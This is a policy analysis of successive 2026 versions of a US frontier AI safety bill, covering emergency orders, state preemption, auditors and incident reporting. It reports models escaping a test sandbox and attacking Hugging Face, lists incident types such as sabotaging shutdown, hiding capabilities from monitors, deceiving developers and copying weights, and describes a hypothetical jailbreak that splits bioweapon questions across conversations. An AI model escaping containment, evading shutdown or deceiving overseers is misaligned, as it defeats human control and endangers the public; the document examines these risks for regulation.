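The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order lapses seven days after that decision unless the Secretary has issued a final order. A developer that asks on the first day can shorten a provisional order to about 38 days. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses also runs the hearing.

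Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. That wait would be a serious matter for a company whose main product was offline. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise.

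An order can restrict a model without shutting it down completely. It can apply only to particular users or purposes, or depend on particular safeguards, for instance by barring public access until a filter works. If a correction could remove the danger, the order must describe that correction. So the July bill provides a way to press a company to make specific changes, but only when the risk is imminent.

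A developer could not easily get around an order by renaming or retraining the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions and later models that the developer trains largely on the original's outputs. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day, and anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Earlier that summer the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and later lifted them, as Lau and colleagues recount. Under the bill, officials could not use export controls to restrict a frontier model if imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their reason. They could still give another reason, such as ordinary national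 security concerns, and the courts would then have to decide whether to believe them.

### What states could no longer do

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development in general. The July bill closes three narrower subjects to them:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them
- outside audits and verification of that work
- reports to government about AI safety incidents.

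States would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies' purchases. The exception for minors settles one of the June disputes, because a law like California's AB 1064 would clearly survive even if it forced companies to change how they train their models. California's law on training data summaries, AB 2013, would probably survive too, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk.

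The clause might not displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Trahan's office gives them as examples of what it is aimed at. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, and "new" is ambiguous. King writes of federal rules taking precedence over "new state laws", which suggests that existing ones might stand. "New" could also mean anything beyond the federal requirements, in which case a state could enforce a copy of the federal rules but could not require more. The phrase "adopt or enforce" and the sponsors' stated aim both point toward displacing the existing laws, but a state could credibly argue in court that its law survives.

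ARI objected that the clause would take effect immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. The bill's text supports this. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the clause would have applied from that day, and the licensing rules would have been due on 30 June. The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, and very large developers would have a year after that first license to hire one. If the first license came at the end of 2027, a company could wait until the end of 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might arrive in mid-2029. Companies would probably go on publishing safety frameworks, as they do now, but for the first year no federal law would require them to.

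The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on the auditing of AI companies, supported the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. This simple change would affect only the starting date of the single national standard that the sponsors wanted. AVERI's statement appears in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of favorable reactions.

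AVERI also asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions. It did not list them there, but the bill contains examples. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary access to a *redacted* copy of the yearly compliance audit, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an *unredacted* copy of anything they publish with redactions. Very large developers need both a compliance audit and an IVO, but the IVO must also report on whether the company is following its framework, so it is unclear how the two should divide the work.

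Carson's warning that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers is partly justified. The provisions on disclosure and audits are tied to catastrophic risk throughout. The provision on incident reports is looser, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Suppose a state required the maker of a medical AI model to tell the health department whenever the model recommended a dangerous dose. That law could fall within the clause, even though nobody would call the problem catastrophic. The exception for laws on the use of AI might not apply, because it does not cover state requirements for how developers evaluate or release a model. Adding the word "catastrophic" to the incident-report provision would solve most of this problem.

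Carson also pointed out that the clause never expires. The July bill would limit the states until Congress changed the law, whereas the June version was much broader but would have lapsed after three years.

### How the groups that opposed the draft responded

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, had called the June draft "net-negative as written", according to King. He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Encode AI, an advocacy group, found it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation described the bill as light-touch and praised it for leaving the rest of the AI industry alone, which was nearly the opposite of why most safety groups liked it.

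Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, moved from opposition to support. In June it had warned that the preemption clause would stop states from passing even light-touch rules on AI transparency and evaluation. Its senior policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, later called the July bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office. Trahan's office attributes the change to the narrower clause, plausibly, since the July text leaves child safety, privacy and consumer protection largely to the states. But the clause does not fully meet the June objection, because states still could not add even modest transparency or evaluation rules of their own on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge seems to have decided that binding federal rules justified that limit, while ARI had not.

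The industry's response was more reserved. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the bill as part of a "continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep working with the sponsors. It did not endorse the bill, and in its statement it took no position on the audits, the fines or the emergency orders.

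## July to November 2026: incidents, a stalled bill and an election

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

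OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released together caused the breach. They escaped the sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised to share its findings, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

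The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule might not have made the news public any sooner, because its 72-hour deadline would have depended on when OpenAI recognized its own models' work. But OpenAI would at least have had to tell the government, if the escape counted as a loss of control.

Trahan told Nextgov that the breach was a preview of catastrophic risk and showed the need for "coherent federal standards". On 10 August Subramanyam and several colleagues asked OpenAI to disclose more about the escape. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

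### The kill switch bill

On 23 July, the day the FRONTIER Act went to committee, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They cited the Hugging Face incident, but the draft that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, three days before anyone disclosed the breach.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 90 days to write rules requiring large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down completely. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

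The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use these controls after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behavior by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
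- a loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The FRONTIER Act lacks this definition of loss of control. The thresholds for deaths and damage are also much lower than that bill's thresholds for a catastrophic risk. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as the FRONTIER Act would allow.

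A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiration date for orders. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum for defying an emergency order in the FRONTIER Act.

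*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over any AI system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's posted text is narrower because it lets the Secretary act only after an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires only an imminent risk.

DHS also might not have been able to use the power after the Hugging Face breach. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test. DHS could have argued that the test ended when the models got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied.

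The unreleased model may also have failed the test for coverage, because OpenAI was not yet offering it to customers and it had earned no revenue. The bill requires DHS to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so DHS could fix this without Congress, but it has no such power over the definition of an incident.

The sponsors said the bill also addressed an episode in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Lieu said the government was worried that the models were very good at hacking. A dangerous capability is not a covered incident, so the new power would not have replaced export controls in that case.

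ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had both opposed the June draft over preemption, endorsed the kill switch bill. It would leave state safety laws in place and override state law only to exempt companies' confidential submissions from public records requests. Their support suggests that these groups never disagreed with Trahan about strong federal powers. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favored requiring a shutdown capability. The poll probably reflects how popular the idea is, but it is little evidence of whether voters would accept the shutdown of a service that many of them use.

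### Why the July text looked too weak

The breach exposed a gap in the FRONTIER Act that Fathom had already pointed out. OpenAI's sandbox had failed, and any regulator would want it repaired before the next test. But a break-in at one company probably did not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not have ordered OpenAI to build a better sandbox. They could have received an incident report, and an IVO might have recommended the repair.

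Subramanyam planned to try to close a different gap by adding explicit guidelines on containment, which means keeping a model from reaching systems that its developer has not given it access to. At a think tank event in late August, he said the bill took extensive work on containment for granted, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He hoped that Congress would at least have worked toward a solution by the end of the year.

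The July text supports his complaint. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they protect model weights from theft, but a model can break into another company's computers without anyone having stolen its weights. The Under Secretary could add containment to the minimum requirements for frameworks, but would not have to. But detailed containment rules in a statute could soon become outdated, and Subramanyam was still asking for advice on how to write them. One answer would be to require a containment plan in every framework and let the IVOs judge whether it works.

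At the same event, Hugging Face's AI public policy manager, Ian Reynolds, asked for standardized disclosure so that other companies can learn from an incident and strengthen their defenses. The bill partly provides this, but its reports would go to the government, so they would be of limited use to other companies unless officials passed on what they learned.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill's preemption of state laws does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. Courts often strike down only the unconstitutional part of a law and leave the rest. If a trade group such as NetChoice persuaded a court that the federal transparency rules violated companies' freedom of speech, the court could strike down those rules but leave the ban on state transparency laws, which has no expiry date. Neither level of government would then require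 the disclosures. According to the post, one sentence would fix this, and it is hard to see why the sponsors would object, since they presented preemption as part of a national standard.

### The House leaves without acting

The FRONTIER Act needed a markup in the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose chair, the Kentucky Republican Brett Guthrie, seemed open to AI legislation for a time. On 1 July, three weeks before the bill was introduced, he said that Congress needed a workable AI framework before the end of the year. He thought a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*).

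Two months later Trahan publicly urged the committee to take up the bill. Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that she called existing federal AI governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings revived interest in several existing bills. The House was due to recess from about 18 September until after the election. *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026) reported that a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

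On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter from ten members asking House leaders for urgent action. The letter called the recent incidents "warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Obernolte and two other Republicans signed it, as did Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who had rejected the June draft within hours, since they could all agree that Congress should act without agreeing on preemption.

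OpenAI wanted legislation as well. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, according to Semafor. He praised several "serious" proposals rather than just one.

Johnson did not want Congress to take the lead, and he warned against "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. This is a reasonable concern about a general pause, but the FRONTIER Act would not impose one. Its emergency orders would be temporary and apply to particular models.

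President Trump went further and called the warnings about AI a "hoax". His opposition gave Republican leaders little reason to spend time on a bill he might veto.

Many Democrats also had reservations. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that the preemption clause had made the bill unpopular with certain Democrats and some AI safety advocates, and that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. The article also said that the bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. That was true of the June draft, but the July clause is narrower and permanent. If reporters who covered Congress confused the two texts, some members probably did too, and the narrower clause may have won over fewer critics as a result.

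The committee did not mark up the FRONTIER Act before the House left. The House Science Committee did approve an AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act and an AI Security and Innovation Act, the second with amendments from both parties, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. But by Saxena's count, no AI bill that cleared committee that summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

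### The Senate talks

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in mid-September for a vote on their own bill. It would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. In a letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Government staff would run this program, while the FRONTIER Act relies on government-licensed private auditors. Government testing avoids having companies choose and pay their own examiners, but it requires public money and enough staff who can keep up with the laboratories.

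More powerful senators were negotiating a separate bill. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, was working on it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, was also involved. They had not released a text, but aides told Roll Call that the bill built on an earlier one on AI innovation and accountability, which Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

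*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described this as the most likely vehicle for AI safety legislation in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed on how far to go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks and made her concerns public on 9 September. She opposed a light-touch approach, and also opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing.

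Republican senators tended to want the industry to act first. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax but still wanted companies to work out their own rules first. Congress could then write some of those rules into law and add consequences for breaking them. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, saw no solution heading for a vote and pointed to the short time left.

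By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that, without bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

The dispute resembled the one in the House. Cantwell's position on preemption was conditional, so a strong enough federal standard might have persuaded her to accept it. But each addition to that standard would have made Republicans who wanted the industry to lead less likely to support the bill.

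### The administration's own reviews

While the bill was stalled in Congress, the administration was reviewing frontier models. Trump's June order had provided for a classified test of the models' hacking abilities and for developers to voluntarily give the government access before release, but the administration did not publish its framework for the reviews. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP.

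Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because publishing them could help attackers and developers could train their models to pass them. Those reasons do not justify secrecy about which models the government reviews, who decides on the result, and how a company can object. Without public rules on these points, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike, and a developer may not know what would lead the government to intervene.

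After the reviews, the government was plainly taking an interest in frontier models, so supporters of a statute could move from arguing that it should do so to arguing that its existing powers needed rules. For example, officials had imposed export controls on Anthropic to deal with a model's hacking abilities, which Lieu called an awkward use of the law.

Trahan addressed this at an event in Washington on 15 September. She argued that her bill would let the public see how the government handled AI safety, because the Commerce Department would be responsible for the work instead of national security agencies. That is only partly true of the July text. Companies would publish their frameworks and redacted assessments, but they would send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the government.

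Hawley made a milder case for his own bill. He told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was testing models informally, but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue. A later president could drop an informal program without asking Congress.

Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On that view, a new law would only add constraints, and the July bill would bar him from using other powers, such as export controls, to respond to imminent catastrophic risk. This may help explain why the bill did not appeal to him, even though it would let his own Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

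### The midterm result

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take control of the committees in January. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats retook the House, Solender reported. Others in the party wanted much more than the FRONTIER Act offered. Ro Khanna of California called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, according to Semafor.

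The result weakened the July compromise. A single national standard was probably the main thing the bill offered Republicans and the industry in return for audits and emergency powers. From January, House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes if they stay united. Trahan will therefore depend more on Democrats who disliked preemption and less on Republicans who wanted it.

Even if the bill passes the House easily on Democratic votes, she needs some Republican support to get 60 votes in the Senate and to avoid or override a veto by Trump. Obernolte's support would help more at those two stages than in the House, because it would show other Republicans that the bill was not just a Democratic project.

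The election also gave the two parties opposing incentives on timing. Republicans who wanted to limit state laws had their best chance in the lame duck session, while they still held both chambers. Democrats who wanted to keep those laws had little reason to hurry into a deal, because they could expect better terms in January.

Trahan released her revision 16 days after the election. Calls for earlier federal intervention began in the summer, but the election probably explains more of the change on state laws, because critics had been asking for a federal floor since June without getting one.

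## 19 November 2026: how federal officials could order corrections

Under the July bill, federal officials could make a company fix weak safeguards only if a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November revision would let them act earlier. An outside evaluator would look for weaknesses and recommend corrections. If the developer still did not adequately reduce a catastrophic risk, officials could issue a corrective order listing the changes it had to make. A company that ignored the order would face civil penalties and a court order.

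### Whose revision it is

Rep. Jay Obernolte does not appear to have joined the revision. In July his office announced the bill under both his and Trahan's names. The November release, as carried by Targeted News Service, is from Trahan alone and refers to "her updated" act. Hashim and colleagues also report that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill. Only *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) credits them jointly, and it also calls the act bipartisan. Faisal may have assumed that the July partnership still held in November.

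LegiScan lists Obernolte first among the sponsors of H.R. 9925 and still shows the July text, which does not provide for corrective orders.

The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office left out several parts of the July bill, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, the immunity of IVOs from most lawsuits, and the rule that courts generally could not review a provisional emergency order. So when the November summary omits a point, Trahan may not have decided it yet, or her staff may have decided it and left it out.

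### The office and the companies it would oversee

Faisal reports that the revision would give the Commerce Department a new Office of AI Security. An assistant secretary would run it, and the Senate would have to confirm that person. The July bill gave the work to an under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint. An assistant secretary normally ranks lower, but senators could question the nominee in public about their technical knowledge and willingness to act against a large company. The official still would not be independent, because a president can normally dismiss an assistant secretary at any time.

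Senate confirmation would also take time, so if the new text keeps the July bill's 180-day deadlines for writing rules, the rules could be due before anyone is confirmed to write them. The text should at least specify who can sign a corrective order while the post is empty.

A LessWrong post on the July bill, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objected that the new under secretary existed only as a definition. The June draft had a full section setting up CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI center. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section* describes a center with its own director and a list of technical subjects to work on, such as models' resistance to attack and tampering. According to the post, the draft also let the government pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows and gave it wider power to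 charge fees. A named office with a confirmed head answers the objection about the definition, but does not by itself provide money or higher salaries. The office will also have to recruit from the same small group of people as the AI laboratories whose work it judges.

Faisal also reports that outside evaluations would be mandatory for frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. In July the figure was also $5 billion, but over 36 months, which is an average of about $1.7 billion a year, and a company needed at least $10 billion in AI spending as well. Faisal mentions no spending test. The article is short and may have simplified the rule, so the difference could be a real change or a slip. If it is a real change, it would move companies in both directions:

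- A developer that earns $2 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI in three years needed an IVO under the July bill. It would not need an evaluator under an annual revenue test.
- A developer that earns $6 billion a year and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years did not need an IVO in July. It would need an evaluator now.

The second change seems sensible, since a company can train a dangerous model for less than $10 billion. The first is harder to defend, and it would leave in place the loophole King found in July for research companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions one possible example, Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory with a reported value of $32 billion. A revenue test would not cover such a company if it sold nothing, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

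It is also unclear whether officials could send a corrective order to a company too small for mandatory evaluation. The July bill's emergency power covered frontier developers of every size, and the corrective power could be equally broad. But officials would mostly learn about weaknesses from evaluators, which smaller companies would not have, so an incident report might be the only thing that brought such a company to the office's attention.

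### Evaluators the company does not choose

The revision would guarantee evaluators access to the developers they examine. On paper, the July bill already entitled an IVO to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed, "upon request". The company could set security rules if it tailored them narrowly to protecting its secrets, and the IVO had to describe any serious limits in its report.

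The weak point is that an outsider has to know what to request, and an auditor who has never heard of a training run will not ask for its logs. The "embedded access" that Trahan described in her December op-ed would help, because people who work inside a laboratory hear about projects that nobody has written up yet. But evaluators who spend months alongside a company's engineers may come to see things as the engineers do. Bank regulators have long had this problem with examiners who work inside large banks, and they partly deal with it by rotating the examiners.

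The larger change is that the government would assign the evaluators, whereas in July the developer chose its own IVO.

Some evidence from pollution auditing suggests that assignment helps. Economists led by Esther Duflo ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For other factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

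The result may not fully apply to AI. A second inspector can remeasure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. The Gujarat reform also changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them. If the government assigns an evaluator but the company negotiates the fee, some of the pressure to please the company will remain.

If the government assigned qualified evaluators by lottery or fixed rotation, the assignments would be hard to manipulate. An official who chose case by case could send a lenient evaluator to a friendly company and a harsh one to its rival. Few candidates may be available at first, and some will have worked for one of the companies or will hope to.

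Trahan is changing a part of the bill that already had supporters. In July Nat Purser, U.S. policy director at the AI auditing institute AVERI, said the bill's "strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence", according to Capitol Releases. King's argument for IVOs was that they would compete for clients by being fast and competent. Assigning evaluators would remove most of that competition, so the government would have to check the quality of their work itself.

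Evaluators would have a duty to recommend corrections. The July bill also required an IVO's reports to include any corrections it recommended. To get a license, an IVO had to explain its procedure for "prescribing" corrective action and checking that the company had carried it out. The word "prescribing" suggests that the drafters intended more than advice, but the bill never expressly required the company to do what the IVO prescribed.

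Once officials can turn evaluators' recommendations into orders, evaluators will probably have to write recommendations precise enough to enforce. Companies will have more reason to dispute each finding, and perhaps to tell on-site evaluators less.

### A longer list of incidents

Officials would also learn about risks from the companies' own reports, and the revision widens what companies have to report.

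The revised bill adds near misses to what companies must report. Suppose an AI agent in a test writes working login details for an outside server into a file, but the test ends before it can use them. Under the July bill, the company could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report, because nobody had stolen the model, no harm had followed and the company had never quite lost control. But the next test might run long enough for an agent to use such details.

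Aviation shows how useful such reports can be and what makes people willing to file them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report close calls, including their own mistakes, to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. Under Trahan's plan, reports may instead go to the same office that issues corrective orders, as the July bill's design suggests. A company might then interpret "near miss" as narrowly as it could. Some protection for prompt and honest reports would help, as long as officials could still order repairs.

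A near miss also leaves little evidence outside the company, so the rule would depend heavily on employees to report it. ARI complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, a gap that would matter more under a rule covering near misses.

The July list already included models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The revision also covers deceptive models, and its effect will depend heavily on whether these limits stay. Without the risk requirement, a company might have to report every time a coding agent falsely claimed to have run a test, which would produce thousands of trivial reports. But the requirement also leaves the company to decide for itself whether a lie was dangerous, even though it may not understand why the model lied.

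The revised bill also adds incidents involving critical infrastructure. Under the July bill, harm had to result from a catastrophic risk. If an AI agent with permission to manage a regional power company's equipment made a bad decision and cut off electricity to one county for six hours, the developer could argue that this was an ordinary accident outside the July list. Most people would want the government to know about it. But federal policy has long treated 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including food, finance and commercial buildings, so the term needs a definition that excludes events such as a scheduling error at a shopping mall.

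Finally, the revision would cover incidents that a developer should have known about. Under the July version, the 72 hours begin when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which gives a company little reason to look for incidents. If a company's logs showed that a model had copied its own weights, but nobody read the logs for three weeks, the company would still be on time if it reported within three days of reading them. Under the new standard, it could be in violation for not reading them sooner.

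After an incident like the Hugging Face breach, officials could therefore ask whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner that its sandbox had failed. They would still need a way to decide when the time limit began, and probably a minimum standard for how closely a company must monitor its own models.

More reports mean more work for the under secretary, whom the July bill required to review every report from a developer and, from January 2028, to send Congress an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident in the July bill required no harm, so the government would already have received many early warnings. The post says the problem was that officials could "still only act on large events".

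### From a finding to a court order

Before ordering a correction, officials would first have to find that the developer has not adequately reduced a catastrophic risk. The risk would not have to be imminent, so officials could act when a safeguard fails in testing, before anyone exploits the failure.

If the revision keeps the July definition of catastrophic risk, that definition would also limit what the orders could be about. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the harm has to come from the model doing one of three things:

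- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. If a court read the definition as written, officials could not use a corrective order to change the political opinions a chatbot expresses.

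The order could name a method, such as a monitor that watches for dangerous requests spread over several conversations. It could instead set a result, such as refusing a certain share of the evaluator's test requests, and leave the method to the company. Setting a result requires less engineering knowledge from officials and allows a better solution than theirs. But a company may train its model to pass that particular test without making the model much safer, so the evaluator would need to keep some of the test questions secret.

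The evaluator would often be the obvious person to check whether the correction worked. If the evaluator also proposed the correction, they would be checking their own idea. Using a second evaluator would be more reliable, but it would take more time and give another person access to the company's secrets.

A very rich company might treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but if it disobeys a court order, it is in contempt, and the judge can keep increasing the sanctions until it complies. The July bill allowed the Attorney General to ask for injunctions to enforce its reporting and audit rules. For emergency orders, it also required the court to order compliance once the government had shown a violation, without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm. If the new text lacks a similar provision for corrective orders, a judge could weigh the company's losses against a harm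 that has not happened yet and decline to enforce the order.

Trahan would also have to change the part of the July bill that made emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of *imminent* catastrophic risk. The bill counted "conditioning" a model's use as a restriction. If officials ordered a company to repair a safeguard and the danger then became imminent, the company could argue that the corrective order was no longer valid because only an emergency order would do. One sentence exempting corrective orders would prevent them from becoming easier to resist as the danger grew.

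The main differences between the two versions are these:

| Step | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the federal office | Under secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Assistant secretary, confirmed by the Senate |
| Who needs outside evaluation | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue, according to Faisal |
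| Who picks the evaluator | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The government |
| Access | On request, under the company's security rules | Guaranteed and "embedded" |
| Recommended corrections | The developer must reply within 14 days but need not agree | Officials can make corrections binding |
| When officials can order changes | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Also when a developer has not adequately reduced a catastrophic risk |
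| Incidents | Four kinds, once the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred | Also near misses, critical infrastructure, and incidents the developer should have known about |
| If the company refuses | Fines and injunctions for breaking audit rules, but not for rejecting a recommendation | Civil penalties and court orders for ignoring a corrective order |

### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented, and so is the company. It uses the July bill's timetable where the summary gives none.

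Tamarack earns $8 billion a year. It has trained a new model, which its own researchers already use, and plans to release it on 20 April. An evaluator assigned by the Office of AI Security tests whether the model will help someone make a biological weapon. The model refuses direct requests. But when the evaluator breaks the job into small questions and spreads them over several conversations, in 12 of 200 attempts the model gives useful help that is not publicly available. On 1 March the evaluator reports this and recommends that Tamarack monitor users across conversations.

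**Internal models.** Tamarack has not released the model, and the summary leaves open whether corrective orders would cover internal use, as the July bill's assessments and emergency orders did. If they would not, the office would have to wait until 20 April to order a repair that the company could have made in March. In the meantime, researchers using the model could misuse it or have their accounts stolen.

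**Standard of proof.** On 15 March Tamarack replies that cross-conversation monitoring would be expensive and require storing more of its users' private messages. It installs a stricter filter instead. The evaluator repeats the test, and the model now helps in 5 of 200 attempts. Tamarack's biologists say those five answers contain mistakes that would ruin a real attempt, but the evaluator's biologists disagree.

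Whether Tamarack has adequately reduced the risk depends on how sure officials have to be. The disagreement between the biologists may be enough to stop them if they must show that the remaining risk is more likely than not to be serious, but they can go ahead if they only need reasonable grounds for concern. The July bill required "adequate evidence" for a provisional emergency order that a company challenged at a hearing, but did not define the term. The meaning of "adequately reduced" is just as important. If the revision keeps the July test, under which a model's benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, Tamarack will point to the model's benefits for medical research.

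**Deadlines.** On the July timetable, the government and Tamarack both receive the evaluator's findings on 1 March. The evaluator gives an opinion on Tamarack's response by 22 March, and Tamarack has until 31 March, 20 days before the public release, to send that opinion to the government. The summary gives no deadline for officials to decide. If they receive the opinion on 31 March and then take 60 days, the order arrives on 30 May, 40 days after the release. The company also needs a deadline to make the correction. Two weeks might be enough to adjust a filter but far too short to build a reliable monitoring system.

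**Halting training or release.** Officials decide quickly and order the monitoring on 10 April. Tamarack says the monitoring will take three months to build and that it will release the model on 20 April as planned. Trahan wrote in her op-ed that officials could pause a model when its developer fails to deal adequately with a catastrophic risk, but the summary leaves open whether a corrective order could do this or only an emergency order could.

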